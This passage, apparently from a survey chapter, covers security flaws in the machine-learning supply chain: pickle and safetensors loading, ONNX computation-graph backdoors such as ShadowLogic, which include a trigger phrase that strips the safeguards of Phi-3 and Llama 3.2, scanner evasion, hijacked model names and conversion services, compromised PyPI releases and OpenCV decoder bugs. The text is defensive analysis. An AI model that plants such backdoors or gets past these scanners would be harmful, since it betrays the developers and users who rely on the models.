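In the outline on the BSides Las Vegas page, Hussain lists pickle as the first example of an incubated exploit and classifies it as input-handling code that does more than its job requires. The other five categories of input-handling bug are overly complex input formats, programs that interpret the same input differently, code that mixes parsing with validation, programs that accept invalid input, and incomplete format specifications. Restricted pickle loaders, which allow only certain functions, are listed under invalid input because researchers have found ways to exploit badly written ones automatically. One example of differing interpretations, from the YOLOv7 audit discussed in a later section, is a model whose behaviour changes when PyTorch converts it to the TorchScript format.

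Another example comes from safetensors, a format that Hugging Face released in 2022 as a safer alternative to pickle. A safetensors file begins with a header in JSON, a common text format for named values. The header gives the name, number type, dimensions and position of each table of weights, and the weights themselves follow. Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023) audited the format's software for Trail of Bits in *Safetensors Library Security Assessment*. They noticed that neither the JSON standards nor the safetensors documentation specified what a program should do if a name occurs twice. Hugging Face's own library rejects the file, Python's built-in JSON reader keeps the last entry, and a popular reader for the Go programming language keeps the first.

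A small invented file shows the consequence. Take the three-input detector from the first section, with inputs (1, 1, 2), and add a fourth input that is 1 if the picture contains a yellow umbrella and 0 if it does not. The header lists the weights twice:

```
{"weights": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [4], "data_offsets": [0, 16]},
 "weights": {"dtype": "F32", "shape": [4], "data_offsets": [16, 32]}}
```

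Each entry points to four numbers, each four bytes long. Bytes 0 to 15 hold the weights (1, −2, 0.5, 0), where the last weight is 0, so the umbrella doesn't affect the score. Bytes 16 to 31 hold the weights (1, −2, 0.5, −3). The bias is 0.5 as before, and a positive score means "person". In this example, neither program checks whether the header accounts for every byte.

| Program's rule for repeated names | Weights loaded | Score without umbrella | Score with umbrella |
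|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the first entry | (1, −2, 0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Keep the last entry | (1, −2, 0.5, −3) | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| Reject the file | None | None | None |

If the developers test the file with the first program and the warehouse uses the second, the backdoor will work only at the warehouse. The developers will find no fault even if they happen to photograph an umbrella.

Dahlgren and colleagues rated this flaw as low in severity. They inferred the danger from the documented behaviour of the JSON readers and described no attack on a real pipeline. Hugging Face responded by improving the format's documentation, which does not change how other people's software behaves.

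The auditors also found that the library ignored extra data at the end of a file. Some formats, such as ZIP and PDF, tolerate extra data at the beginning, so an attacker could append a file in one of those formats to a safetensors file and the result would be valid in both. Dahlgren and colleagues built working examples that combined safetensors with PDF, ZIP and two other machine-learning formats, Keras and TFRecords. The PDF of their report is also a ZIP archive that contains the examples. An attacker could combine a clean safetensors model with a backdoored Keras model, and which one runs would depend on the program that opens the file. Hugging Face's library now refuses files with extra data at the end.

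By a review in April 2023, Hugging Face had resolved nine of the ten problems in the audit. The tenth, which the auditors rated as informational, was that the library accepts empty tables of weights. Hugging Face kept this behaviour because PyTorch produces such tables. One of the nine resolved problems was in the script that converts PyTorch models to safetensors. The script loaded the original pickle file without restrictions, so anyone converting a malicious model would run its code. Hugging Face added a warning and a confirmation message but did not restrict the loading.

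Hussain's example of an overly complex format is ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange), which developers use to move models between frameworks. They often run ONNX models with a program called ONNX Runtime. The outline of Hussain's talk cites a proof of concept called LobotoMl that inserts a backdoor through an ONNX file. A DEF CON talk, *Loading Models, Launching Shells* (2025), described ways to make ONNX and five other supposedly harmless formats run an attacker's code, relying only on the default behaviour of common libraries. Kellas and colleagues agree that some ONNX operations can be abused in specific settings, but knew of no real attacks that used them.

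### Backdoors in the computation graph

An ONNX file can also contain a backdoor that runs no code outside the model. The file stores a computation graph, which specifies the operations the model performs on an input and their order. The security company HiddenLayer found that an attacker can add operations to this graph without retraining the model, and named the technique ShadowLogic.

HiddenLayer first tried it on the image classifier ResNet, which chooses among 1,000 categories. The added branch receives the same picture as the rest of the model and looks for pure red pixels. Its output t is 1 if it finds any and 0 otherwise. The graph multiplies t by a constant c and adds the result to the normal scores s, so the final output is

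s + t·c.

The added term is zero when a picture has no red pixels, so the model behaves exactly as before. If there are red pixels, a suitable c makes the attacker's category win whatever else is in the picture. HiddenLayer tested the altered model on eleven pictures, including ones of a German shepherd, a parachute and a hammer. The model classified all of them correctly, but after the team added a red square to each, it labelled every one as a tench, a type of fish.

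A second demonstration is closer to the warehouse case. HiddenLayer altered the object detector YOLO so that it stopped reporting people whenever it detected a person and a cup in the same scene. An intruder could therefore go unreported just by carrying a cup. The attacker needs write access to the model file but does not have to edit the video.

The technique also works on language models. HiddenLayer made Microsoft's Phi-3 output a fixed sentence after a trigger word. *ShadowLogic*, a later paper on the technique, describes a graph backdoor that removes the safeguards of Phi-3 and Llama 3.2 when a prompt begins with a trigger phrase. Its success rate is above 60%. Anyone can view a graph with free software, and extra branches may stand out to someone who knows the original design, so the paper's method disguises the added operations as ordinary parts of the model.

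Graph backdoors may last longer than backdoors trained into the weights. Ring and Divyanshu (2025), in *Persistent Backdoors*, compared the two in a small security-camera model that decides whether a picture contains a person. A red square in the corner triggered the answer "no person". The graph backdoor worked on every test image with the square. It still did after the researchers converted the model to ONNX and to TensorRT, Nvidia's format for fast execution, and after they trained the original version further on clean pictures. The trained backdoor worked on 74% of images at first and on 36% after further training on clean pictures.

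Ring and Divyanshu describe this as a loss of more than half, but it was probably total, since the unaltered model, which was not very accurate, also missed the person in 36% of the pictures with the red square. The comparison is still limited, because the trained backdoor was weak from the start and had reduced the model's accuracy on normal images from 77% to 67%, which a careful developer would notice. HiddenLayer, which published the work, also sells a scanner that detects graph backdoors.

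### How common pickle is and what restricted loaders block

In March 2025, Kellas and colleagues examined 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that each had at least 1,000 downloads a month. About 45% contained a pickle model, and these repositories had more than 2.1 billion downloads a month in total. That figure overstates how often people load pickle files, because 1.7 billion of the downloads came from repositories that also offer a safetensors version. Repositories with only pickle models had more than 400 million.

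Newer repositories use pickle less. In *DITTO*, Qin, Li and colleagues (2026) found pickle models in 9.3% of 10,023 popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Kellas and colleagues included old repositories and identified formats by file extension alone, so the difference between the two percentages does not directly measure a decline. Large organisations still use pickle. The most popular pickle model in the newer sample came from OpenAI and had 7.2 million downloads a month.

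PyTorch's weights-only unpickler, the default since version 2.6, is a restricted loader that imports only functions on a short approved list. Kellas and colleagues checked 1,426 popular repositories that offered only pickle models. In 219 of them (15.4%), at least one model needed a function that the loader does not allow. Many of these functions came from well-known libraries. To keep such models working, some library developers turn the protection off. The text-processing library flair does this, so the restricted loader does not protect people who load a malicious model through flair.

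PickleBall, the loader that Kellas and colleagues built, makes a separate list of approved functions for each library. It analyses the library's source code to find which functions a genuine model of that type needs, and blocks the rest. If a file refers to an unapproved function, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and raises an error only if the model uses that object. This also prevents an attacker from attaching harmful code to the model to run later, as two of the Sleepy Pickle demonstrations did.

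The team tested both loaders on 252 benign and 84 malicious models. Both blocked every malicious model. PickleBall correctly loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), and PyTorch's loader 157 (62.3%). Most of PickleBall's failures were YOLO models. It loaded only 19 of the 63, mainly because the YOLO libraries refer to the same function by different names. PyTorch's loader accepted none of them. PickleBall loaded 96% of the other benign models. The developers of a vision system like the warehouse detector would therefore benefit least from PickleBall.

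The perfect score against malicious models warrants some caution. Scanners had already found 82 of the 84, so the test contained few attacks designed to evade detection. Qin and colleagues later inspected one of the 82 and concluded it was harmless. Kellas and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might be able to combine approved functions to cause harm, although they knew of no such attack.

In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report what they believe is the first attack to get past PyTorch's restricted loader. A 2025 DEF CON talk, *Safe Harbor or Hostile Waters*, had already questioned PyTorch's advice that weights-only loading is safe, because of risks in the TorchScript engine. Restricted loading stops the attacks researchers have collected from Hugging Face, but does not make an untrusted pickle file safe to open.

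### How well scanners work

A scanner examines a model file before anyone loads it and flags suspicious functions. Hugging Face scans uploaded models this way. Qin and colleagues tested four scanners, including their own, DITTO, on 959 benign and 92 malicious models. The error rates below cover only the files that each scanner could process.

| Scanner | Files processed | Malicious files missed | Benign files flagged |
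|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

Kellas and colleagues similarly found that ModelScan missed 10.7% of their malicious models. They also tested ModelTracer, which loads the file and monitors what it does. ModelTracer raised no false alarms but missed 47.6%, partly because it does not flag reading and writing files as suspicious.

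False alarms matter because most models are harmless. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 uploaded pickle files are malicious. At the rates in the table, PickleScan would find all 10 but also flag about 2,870 harmless files, and users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. DITTO would flag about 70 harmless files. Qin and colleagues inspected the 21 files in their sample of popular repositories that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" and found nothing malicious. Most were YOLO models that use a legitimate function attackers also use.

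DITTO makes fewer errors because it checks what a file does with a function as well as the function's name. It follows the pickle instructions without executing the risky ones, extracts the relevant steps and gives them to a language model to judge. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model used: with GPT-4.1-nano in place of the default, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files, while with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite it made no mistakes. The language model may also be open to prompt injection through text in the file, though DITTO still detected the attack when the researchers tried this in a preliminary test.

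Scanners do much worse on files designed to evade them. Liu and colleagues found 22 ways in which five common frameworks can end up loading a pickle file, and the four scanners they tested missed 19 of them entirely. They also identified 133 functions that an attacker could misuse, 89% of which escaped even the best scanner. Pradhan and colleagues tested ten scanners a year later, and their most effective attack evaded detection 63% of the time. Developers respond to such findings, and in one comparison by Pradhan and colleagues, six of eight scanners caught a sample of Liu and colleagues' attacks. But when Qin and colleagues tried seven other files from Liu and colleagues' research on ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling, none of the three scanners could process any of them. A clean scan is therefore good evidence that a file doesn't contain a copied attack, but it does little to rule out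 a new one.

### What safetensors solves

Trail of Bits considers scanners and restricted loaders ineffective against a dedicated attacker, and recommends using safetensors and getting models from trusted organisations. A safetensors file contains only numbers and their descriptions, so it gives the loader no functions to call, which removes the route to code execution that pickle provides. Using safetensors would also have prevented the data theft and malicious links in the Sleepy Pickle demonstrations, since both depended on replacing the model's functions.

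Safetensors would not have prevented the bleach advice. That attack only changed weights, so an attacker could change them first and save the result as a valid safetensors file. The attacker would lose the time-zone check, and a user could find the change by comparing the weights with the originals, but only if they had the originals. Safetensors also would not stop a backdoor planted by poisoning, such as the yellow umbrella. Kellas and colleagues therefore exclude harmful weights from their tests, treating them as a separate problem that needs other defences.

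Files that accompany the weights can also be dangerous. Kellas and colleagues found modified versions of Llama 4, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-R1 whose publishers had included an extra pickle file containing the training settings. Trail of Bits notes that a malicious pickle file can corrupt a model it doesn't contain if the victim loads both together.

A safetensors file does not contain the model's computation graph either, so the program must get the model's structure from elsewhere, often from configuration files or Python code in the same repository. Zafran's *FaceHugger vulnerabilities in Hugging Face Diffusers open door to supply chain attacks* describes flaws in how Diffusers, a Hugging Face library, handles such code. A setting in Diffusers is meant to block code from a repository unless the user has chosen to trust it. But the library downloaded a model in two requests and applied the check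 only to the first, so an ordinary download could lead to code execution even if the weights were harmless.

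## Registries, updates and build pipelines that deliver the wrong model

Scanners and safe file formats limit what a model file can do, but they do not show whether it is the file the user meant to install. An attacker who replaces the file on its way from the publisher can change the model's weights and often run code as well.

Suppose the warehouse's developers download a detector from Hugging Face, retrain it, convert it and install it on the inference server. The table lists the steps and a typical check at each, though practice varies between organisations.

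| Step | Typical check | What an attacker gains by replacing the file |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher's account | Password or access token | A new version under a trusted name |
| Registry | Malware scan | Every user who downloads the model, if the file passes the scan |
| Name and version | Whether a model of that name exists | Every program that requests the model by name |
| Download | The registry's TLS certificate | One victim's copy, if the connection is unencrypted or the program ignores the certificate |
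| Cache | Whether a stored copy is present | A changed model that stays in use after the registry's copy is clean |
| Conversion | Whether the result loads and has about the right size | A changed model in a format that users consider safe |
| Deployment | Performance tests and a manual review | The model that actually runs |

The last and most thorough check is approval before release. *Towards Secure MLOps* (2025), a survey of attacks on machine-learning pipelines, describes an approval stage where a model must pass automated performance tests and human review. But a model with the yellow umbrella backdoor would still pass the performance tests.

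### Names and versions

Hugging Face identifies a model by the publisher's account name followed by the model's name. Many programs contain such an identifier and load whatever model is stored under it. In *Model Namespace Reuse*, Saraf and Balassiano (2025) of the security company Palo Alto Networks found that after a publisher deletes its account, anyone can register the account name again and upload a different model under the old identifier.

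If the publisher deleted the account, downloads fail until the attacker registers the name, which gives the victim some warning. But if the publisher first transferred its models to another account, for example after a company takeover, Hugging Face redirects requests for the old identifier to the new one. Programs keep working, so nobody has a reason to update them. Once the attacker registers the old name, the redirection stops and the same programs download the attacker's model without interruption.

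Saraf and Balassiano tested this on two cloud platforms that offer Hugging Face models. On Google's Vertex AI, they found models that Google still listed as verified although the publishers' accounts no longer existed. They re-registered one of the account names, uploaded a model containing code that connected back to their server, and deployed it through Vertex AI. The code gave them access to the container running the model. The same method worked on Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry. They also found reusable names in thousands of open-source projects. Google now scans daily for models without an owner and blocks their deployment, but Saraf and Balassiano consider the underlying problem unsolved.

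Both demonstrations ended in code execution. An attacker who supplies the whole file could also plant a backdoor in the model's weights, though the researchers did not do this.

Pinning the version prevents this substitution. Hugging Face stores each model as a Git repository, and Git gives each saved state an identifier computed from its contents. A program that requests a particular identifier receives those contents or an error, even if someone else now owns the account name. If the program doesn't specify a version, it receives the latest one. Specifying a branch such as "main" or a tag such as "v1.0.0" gives little protection because the repository's owner can point either at different contents.

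Few projects pin their models. Hinds and Kammel, in *Silent Injection*, searched 50,000 leading GitHub repositories and found 1,668 that use Transformers, Hugging Face's main model library. They classified 1,618 (97%) as unsafe, 48 as partly safe and 2 as safe. Their headline figure of 99% apparently includes the partly safe ones. The audit measures exposure, since an unpinned download is harmless as long as the publisher is honest and keeps control of the account. Pinning also has a drawback, because developers must notice and install the publisher's corrections themselves.

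Pinning a package to a version number is less secure than pinning it to a hash of its contents, because files can be added to an existing version. On PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, one release can contain several files, and an attacker with a stolen publishing token used to be able to add a file to a years-old release. Willison (2026) quotes PyPI's July 2026 announcement that it now rejects new files for releases more than 14 days old. PyPI knew of no attacker who had used this method.

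### Conversion and upload services

Hugging Face runs a service that converts PyTorch models to safetensors, and any user can submit any public model to it. An official bot then sends the model's owner a pull request, a proposed change that the owner can accept or reject. The service used the script that Dahlgren and colleagues had criticised for loading pickle files without restrictions. The warning that Hugging Face added helps people who run the script by hand, but the hosted service still loaded files submitted by strangers.

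HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* (February 2024) describes an attack on this service. HiddenLayer submitted a PyTorch model with added code, and the code ran on the live service and contacted an outside server. The conversion script was supposed to reject a conversion if the file's size changed by more than 1%, but the added code ran before this check and disabled it. The bot's access token was available in the same environment, and an attacker could have used it to send pull requests in the bot's name to any repository on the site.

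HiddenLayer ran code on the real service but did not take the token or alter anyone's model. It concluded that an attacker could probably stay in the service and plant backdoors in every model that users later converted, but it tested this only on an imitation it had built. Owners had good reason to trust the bot, which had made 42,657 contributions. Google had accepted the bot's change to an image model with 3.8 million downloads a month, and HiddenLayer found no sign that anyone had tampered with that model.

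Such an attack would use a security measure against its users. An owner who accepted the change would get a valid safetensors file whose weights could contain a backdoor.

Attackers can also intervene between upload and deployment. Unit 42's *Pickle in the Middle* describes a flaw in Google's Python software for Vertex AI. When a customer uploaded a model without naming a storage location, the software generated a name for one from the customer's project ID and region. It checked whether that location existed but not who owned it. An attacker who knew the project ID could create the location first and receive the customer's upload.

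Google's service read the uploaded file about two and a half seconds later, so the attacker had to replace it before then. Unit 42 used an automatic function that detected the new file after 0.8 seconds and had replaced it by 1.4 seconds. When the customer deployed the model, the replacement ran code that sent the service's credentials to the researchers. They could then read models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including one complete set of trained weights. Unit 42 demonstrated the whole chain, from file replacement to model extraction, in its own test environment.

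The attack worked only if the customer had not already created the default storage location in that region. Google fixed the flaw in March and April 2026 by adding a random part to the location's name and checking who owns the location. The Hacker News (2026) reports that Unit 42 saw no sign of real attackers using the flaw.

### Three compromised updates

NowSecure (2015) found that an attacker who controlled a Samsung phone's network traffic could abuse the keyboard's update mechanism to run code with system privileges. The keyboard fetched language packs, which contain data for predicting words, over unencrypted HTTP, and the owner did not have to request an update. According to the vulnerability database Vulners, a second flaw let a malicious archive write files outside the language-pack folder on the Galaxy S4, S4 Mini, S5 and S6. The demonstration used this flaw to write into the directory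 where Android keeps compiled app code. The researchers attacked the phone through a model update, but the published result is code execution, with no change to the word predictions.

In the second case, a real attacker compromised the Ultralytics vision library, which provides the YOLO11 object detector and had 61 million downloads. *Ultralytics Python Package Compromise Deploys Cryptominer* (Schulz, Tracey and colleagues, 2024) dates the attack to between 4 and 7 December 2024. The attacker opened two draft pull requests whose branch names contained commands, and the project's automated build system ran those commands. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) traces the next step to the build cache, which stores files for reuse between builds. The official build process took malicious code from the cache and packed it into two releases.

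The developers published clean versions, but the attacker then uploaded two more malicious releases, this time directly to PyPI with an old publishing token that the project had not revoked when it adopted short-lived credentials. Three of the four releases installed a program that mined the cryptocurrency Monero on the victim's computer. The other collected environment variables, which often contain passwords and access keys. It sent two requests from each Linux machine and reached the receiving service's limit of 100 requests in 43 seconds. Forty-four of these requests came from GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs. Such jobs can install a new version without anyone looking at it.

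The attacker added code to the class that loads YOLO models and used it to mine cryptocurrency. Code in the same place could also have changed the weights of every detector the class loaded, as in the Sleepy Pickle demonstrations. As far as Schulz and colleagues could tell, the attacker did not touch any model files. Scanners on Hugging Face had flagged several Ultralytics models, but the team judged these to be false alarms.

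LiteLLM is a library that gives programs a single interface to many companies' language models. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI on 24 March 2026. The maintainers believe the attackers got in through Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build pipeline. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) likewise attributes the attack to a publishing token exposed through Trivy. Datadog's *LiteLLM and Telnyx compromised on PyPI* (2026) places the attack in a campaign that began five days earlier with the compromise of Trivy itself.

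The malicious versions searched for cloud credentials, database passwords and other secrets, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes, but advises anyone who installed the package during a longer window, of more than five hours, to check whether they were affected. Users of the official Docker image, which bundles the software with everything it needs, were safe because the image pinned its dependencies to specific versions.

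LiteLLM passes requests to models that run elsewhere, so its package contained no weights to alter. The maintainers' account mentions no tampering with prompts or answers, but an attacker in this position could try to change them, since everything a user sends to the model passes through the library. The stolen credentials could also allow a model attack if they included, for example, the password to a company's model storage, though this was not part of the documented attack.

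LiteLLM responded with a new build pipeline that had isolated environments and stricter controls, but attackers compromised the project again in October. *LiteLLM Compromised in Fresh Supply Chain Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that they used stolen GitHub tokens both to submit malicious releases and to approve them. *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor* (Singh, 2026) describes code that ran every time Python started. The backdoor here is a hidden way into the computer, not a change to a model's behaviour. *Inside the LiteLLM 1.107.0 supply chain compromise* (Mandava, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2026) also describes credential theft and the loading of further code from a remote server. A month later, attackers hijacked Microsoft's package for building AI agents and again added software that steals logins (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official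 Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

### How flagged models spread

A warning on a registry page does not reach the programs that already use the model. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged by January 2026. They found 3,757 of these (22.1%) in the code of 5,040 GitHub repositories. Some uses are harmless, such as those of the most referenced model, a tiny one that Hugging Face made for automated tests.

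The most widely used flagged model outside testing was a sentiment classifier, flagged because its pickle file could run code. It appeared in 449 repositories and 82 web applications hosted by Hugging Face. Other developers had fine-tuned it into 24 new models, only four of which had moved to safetensors. Across the sample, 136 flagged models were the basis for 419 others, and the database had flagged 43 of those too. A backdoor in a model's weights may survive fine-tuning, but malicious code in the model's file normally does not, because saving the new model creates a fresh file.

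Nguyen and colleagues then analysed 1,156 Python files to see how developers load these models. They searched for recurring patterns and found none that verified a hash or the model's origin. The checks they did find before loading were practical, such as whether a stored copy already existed. Their method could miss a check that only a few projects perform. In 48 places, the code explicitly allowed a repository to run its own code.

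The counts could be too low or too high. Nguyen and colleagues regard them as a lower bound because the counts omit models named only in configuration files or downloaded by other means. However, a flagged model is not necessarily malicious. Ultralytics' YOLO11 has the most fine-tuned versions of any flagged model, at 100, and Schulz and colleagues had dismissed the alarms they examined on Ultralytics models. Nguyen and colleagues also count code as unsafe if it omits PyTorch's weights-only setting, although the newer default would protect some of this code on an up-to-date installation.

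### Hashes and signatures

A hash lets the warehouse's developers confirm that the file on their server is the one they tested. Comparing hashes just before deployment would have exposed the swapped file in the Vertex AI attack. For a first download, the developers need to get the correct hash from somewhere the attacker cannot change, because an attacker who hijacks the model's download page can also replace a hash posted there.

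A digital signature links the hash to a publisher. The publisher lists the hashes of all the model's files, including its configuration and code, and signs the list with a private key. The user's software recalculates the hashes and checks the signature with the matching public key. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, applies this method to machine-learning models in its Model Signing project. The user also has to know whose signature to expect, because someone who re-registers an abandoned account name can sign a malicious model with a new key.

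The publisher's signature covers only the files as published, so it no longer matches once the warehouse's developers retrain the detector or convert it to another format. Whoever makes each change would have to sign the new file, and the inference server would have to refuse unsigned files. Nguyen and colleagues did not find even a recurring hash check, which suggests that few open-source projects are close to doing this. LiteLLM began signing its Docker images after the March attack, but only users who check the signatures benefit.

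The Ultralytics attack shows that malicious software can carry a valid signature. PyPI supports attestations, which are signed records of the build process that produced a package. The first two malicious releases had genuine attestations because the project's real build process had produced them. The later two had none, so an installer that required attestations would have rejected them but accepted the first two. Similarly, if a publisher unknowingly trained a detector on poisoned photographs and then signed it, the signature would be valid even though the model contained a backdoor.

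## Flaws in computer-vision libraries and inference servers

Even a genuine, correctly signed model depends on the software that prepares its inputs and returns its answers. Before passing a frame to the warehouse's model, the server decodes it, resizes it and puts its colour channels in the order the model requires. Developers usually write a few lines of Python for this, which call libraries written in C and C++ that process millions of pixels much faster than Python could. OpenCV, one of the most popular of these libraries, began at Intel in 1999, according to Cisco's security research group, Talos. In *On Security Weaknesses and Vulnerabilities in Deep Learning Systems*, Lai, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted about 1.37 million lines of C and C++ in OpenCV and only 35,501 lines of Python.

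C and C++ do not automatically stop a program from writing past the end of the memory it has reserved, an error called a buffer overflow. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Security Risks in Deep Learning Implementations*, found a simple example in OpenCV's decoder for BMP images. The decoder reserved 1,024 bytes for a picture's colour table, enough for 256 colours at four bytes each, but it took the number of colours from the file. If a file declared 1,000 colours, the decoder would write 4,000 bytes, and the last 2,976 would overwrite other data in memory.

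The consequences depend on what the overwritten memory contained. Often the program crashes, and the detector stays out of service until somebody restarts it. If the overwritten data determine which instructions the processor runs next, the attacker may be able to run their own code. If the data are pixels or scores, the program keeps running and gives a wrong prediction without an error message. Security testers have good tools for finding bugs that cause crashes or code execution, but silent errors are harder to find because the program appears to work.

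### Turning a wrong answer into a crash

In *Summoning Demons*, Stevens, Hong and colleagues (2017) looked for silent errors of this kind. They assumed an attacker who can read the program's source code and control some of its inputs, but cannot stop other people from supplying theirs. The attacker wants to corrupt the program's output without being noticed, and is not particularly interested in taking over the machine.

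Their method, steered fuzzing, builds on an ordinary testing technique. A fuzzer changes an input at random, runs the program on the result, and repeats this millions of times, keeping any input that causes a crash. The one they used, American Fuzzy Lop, also favours inputs that reach new parts of the code. It recognises only crashes, so the researchers made the wrong answer cause one:

1. They started with a photograph in which OpenCV's face detector found a face.
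2. They intercepted crashes in the code that reads the image file, so that the fuzzer treated these as normal exits.
3. After the detection step, they added a line that deliberately crashed the program if it had found no faces.
4. They let the fuzzer alter the photograph until it reported a crash.

The fuzzer produced a valid JPEG after 10.1 million altered versions. Google Photos displayed it as a recognisable face, but OpenCV rendered it incorrectly and found no face in it. The method worked in all five trials.

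Stevens and colleagues also examined Malheur, a program that groups malicious software by its behaviour, and the machine-learning library scikit-learn. They found seven bugs in total, three of which received numbers in CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the standard public catalogue of software flaws.

| Program | Bug | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCV | Memory corruption when discarding image data (CVE-2016-1516) | Code execution |
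| OpenCV | Memory corruption in the same step (CVE-2016-1517) | Crash |
| OpenCV | Incorrect rendering of some valid JPEGs | Missed face |
| libarchive, which Malheur uses | Memory corruption from a crafted archive (CVE-2016-1541) | Code execution |
| Malheur | Faulty check on where it writes data | Wrong grouping |
| Malheur | Loss of numerical precision | Wrong grouping in theory, but no working attack |
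| Scikit-learn | Loss of numerical precision | Wrong predictions |

The evidence for these consequences varies. For code execution in OpenCV, the evidence in the paper's text is mainly similar bugs in other image software. The attack on Malheur's data worked, but only with a standard memory protection switched off. The scikit-learn attack requires very large numbers of mixed types in the training data.

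The researchers suggested a simple filter that tries to open each image with a second library and rejects any that will not open. It stopped all but 7 of 3,197 images that crashed OpenCV, a miss rate of 0.22%, although the paper gives 0.0022%. The filter did not stop the images that hid a face, because those were valid files.

Developers took the silent errors less seriously than the others. Bugs that caused only wrong predictions or groupings got no CVE numbers, and developers marked many of them as not worth fixing. One reply to a report of a code execution flaw said of security that "currently it's not among our top priorities", according to slides for a talk on the work by Stevens, Suciu and colleagues.

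### Whether bugs are more powerful than adversarial examples

Stevens and colleagues claim that implementation bugs enable "strictly more powerful attacks" than adversarial machine learning. Taken literally, this means that an attacker who exploits a bug can do everything an attacker using an adversarial example can, and more.

There is good evidence that software flaws can give attackers something more than adversarial examples do. The Malheur bug let one crafted archive overwrite the program's data about samples that other people had submitted, which no adversarial example can do. The attack with the altered photograph required no queries to the target, because the picture was already damaged when it reached the model. Knowing the weights would therefore not help an attacker, and a more robust model would not protect the defender.

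But an adversarial example can do things that the decoder bug cannot. To exploit the bug, an attacker has to control the bytes of the image file. An intruder at the warehouse fence can't do that, because the camera creates the file, but can wear a printed pattern. The photograph attack made a face disappear, whereas many adversarial examples make a classifier output a particular wrong answer. Developers can also fix a decoder with an update, but nobody has a comparable fix for adversarial examples.

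Stevens and colleagues also write that their attack succeeds at the first attempt. The target does process only the finished file, but the attacker first needs millions of attempts on a private copy of the same software. The two kinds of attack suit attackers with different access, so neither is strictly more powerful.

The hidden face is not a hybrid attack as defined here, because it exploits no weakness in what the model learned. A decoder bug could become part of a hybrid attack if it were used to poison training data. Xiao and colleagues noticed that machine-learning frameworks and desktop image viewers sometimes read the same file differently. Someone checking the warehouse's training photographs might therefore see an ordinary picture while the training program learned from a different one. Xiao and colleagues suggested such an attack but did not build it.

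### Where researchers find the bugs

Xiao and colleagues studied three frameworks of the time, TensorFlow, Caffe and Torch. Caffe had about 127,000 lines of its own code but relied on 137 other libraries. Of the dozens of bugs the team found, 15 had CVE numbers, and all 15 were in supporting packages, including 11 in OpenCV.

The team used the BMP bug to attack a sample image classifier that came with Caffe. A crafted picture gave them a remote shell, which let them run commands on the machine hosting the model. They also used a crafted sound file to make a sample sound classifier hang. They argued that memory bugs could change a classification by overwriting the result or skipping part of the calculation, but they did not demonstrate this.

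Xiao and colleagues wrote that Stevens and colleagues had found no vulnerabilities that OpenCV's developers confirmed. But Stevens and colleagues had reported that the maintainers acknowledged three bugs by January 2016.

Xiao and colleagues point out that ordinary fuzzers are also poorly suited to the model itself. A fuzzer looks for inputs that reach new code, but a neural network runs almost every image through the same calculations. The fuzzer therefore gets little guidance towards the rare image that causes, for example, a division by zero.

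Two later studies counted vulnerabilities in the code histories of machine-learning libraries. Harzevili, Shin and colleagues, in *Characterizing and Understanding Software Security Vulnerabilities in Machine Learning Libraries*, found 683 in seven libraries up to September 2021. Memory management errors made up 33%, numerical errors 28.9% and buffer errors 14%. Numerical errors can lead to the other kinds. A signed 32-bit integer can hold at most 2,147,483,647, so if a program uses one to count the pixels in a 50,000 by 50,000 image, the result wraps around from 2.5 billion to about −1.8 billion. If the program then reserves memory based on that number, it will reserve the wrong amount.

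Lai and colleagues found 3,049 vulnerabilities in five frameworks up to January 2023, including 563 in OpenCV. They counted 2,154 in TensorFlow, where Harzevili and colleagues had found 250 about 16 months earlier. TensorFlow's code cannot have worsened that much in that time, so most of the difference must come from how the teams searched and what they counted as a vulnerability. Both teams searched for keywords such as "overflow" and checked the results by hand. The totals are therefore a poor measure of how many bugs an attacker could use.

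Official vulnerability counts are no more reliable. Lai and colleagues found 407 CVE entries for TensorFlow, but only 35 for OpenCV and one for PyTorch. TensorFlow was the only one of the five projects that published its own security advisories, so its higher count may reflect careful reporting. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) identified 312,868 security-related discussions among developers of AI projects, and fewer than 0.1% had a CVE number. Many discussions may concern the same flaw or none at all, but most of what developers discuss never reaches the CVE catalogue.

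Researchers still find new bugs in this old code. In 2019, Cisco Talos reported heap overflows (buffer overflows in memory that a program reserves while it runs) in OpenCV's XML and JSON readers. *Quality-Assured Fuzz Harness Generation via the Four Principles Framework* (2026) reports another heap overflow in the same component, which occurs when it reads YAML or XML and has a low severity score of 3.3 out of 10. *Automatic, Expressive, and Scalable Fuzzing with Stitching* (2026) lists two places where OpenCV reads outside an image's memory.

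Language models now help to write such tests. *Harnessing LLMs for Document-Guided Fuzzing of Python Libraries* (2026) describes a tool that generates inputs from a library's documentation. The tool found nine bugs in OpenCV, whose developers confirmed all nine and had fixed seven. One bug crashed a function for locating corners when a corner was too near the edge of the image, even though the input followed every documented rule. *FuzzAgent* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that found new bugs in the video libraries libvpx and libaom. Several of these bugs are in code that compresses video, so they don't affect a server that only decompresses it.

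### From a video link to control of a vLLM server

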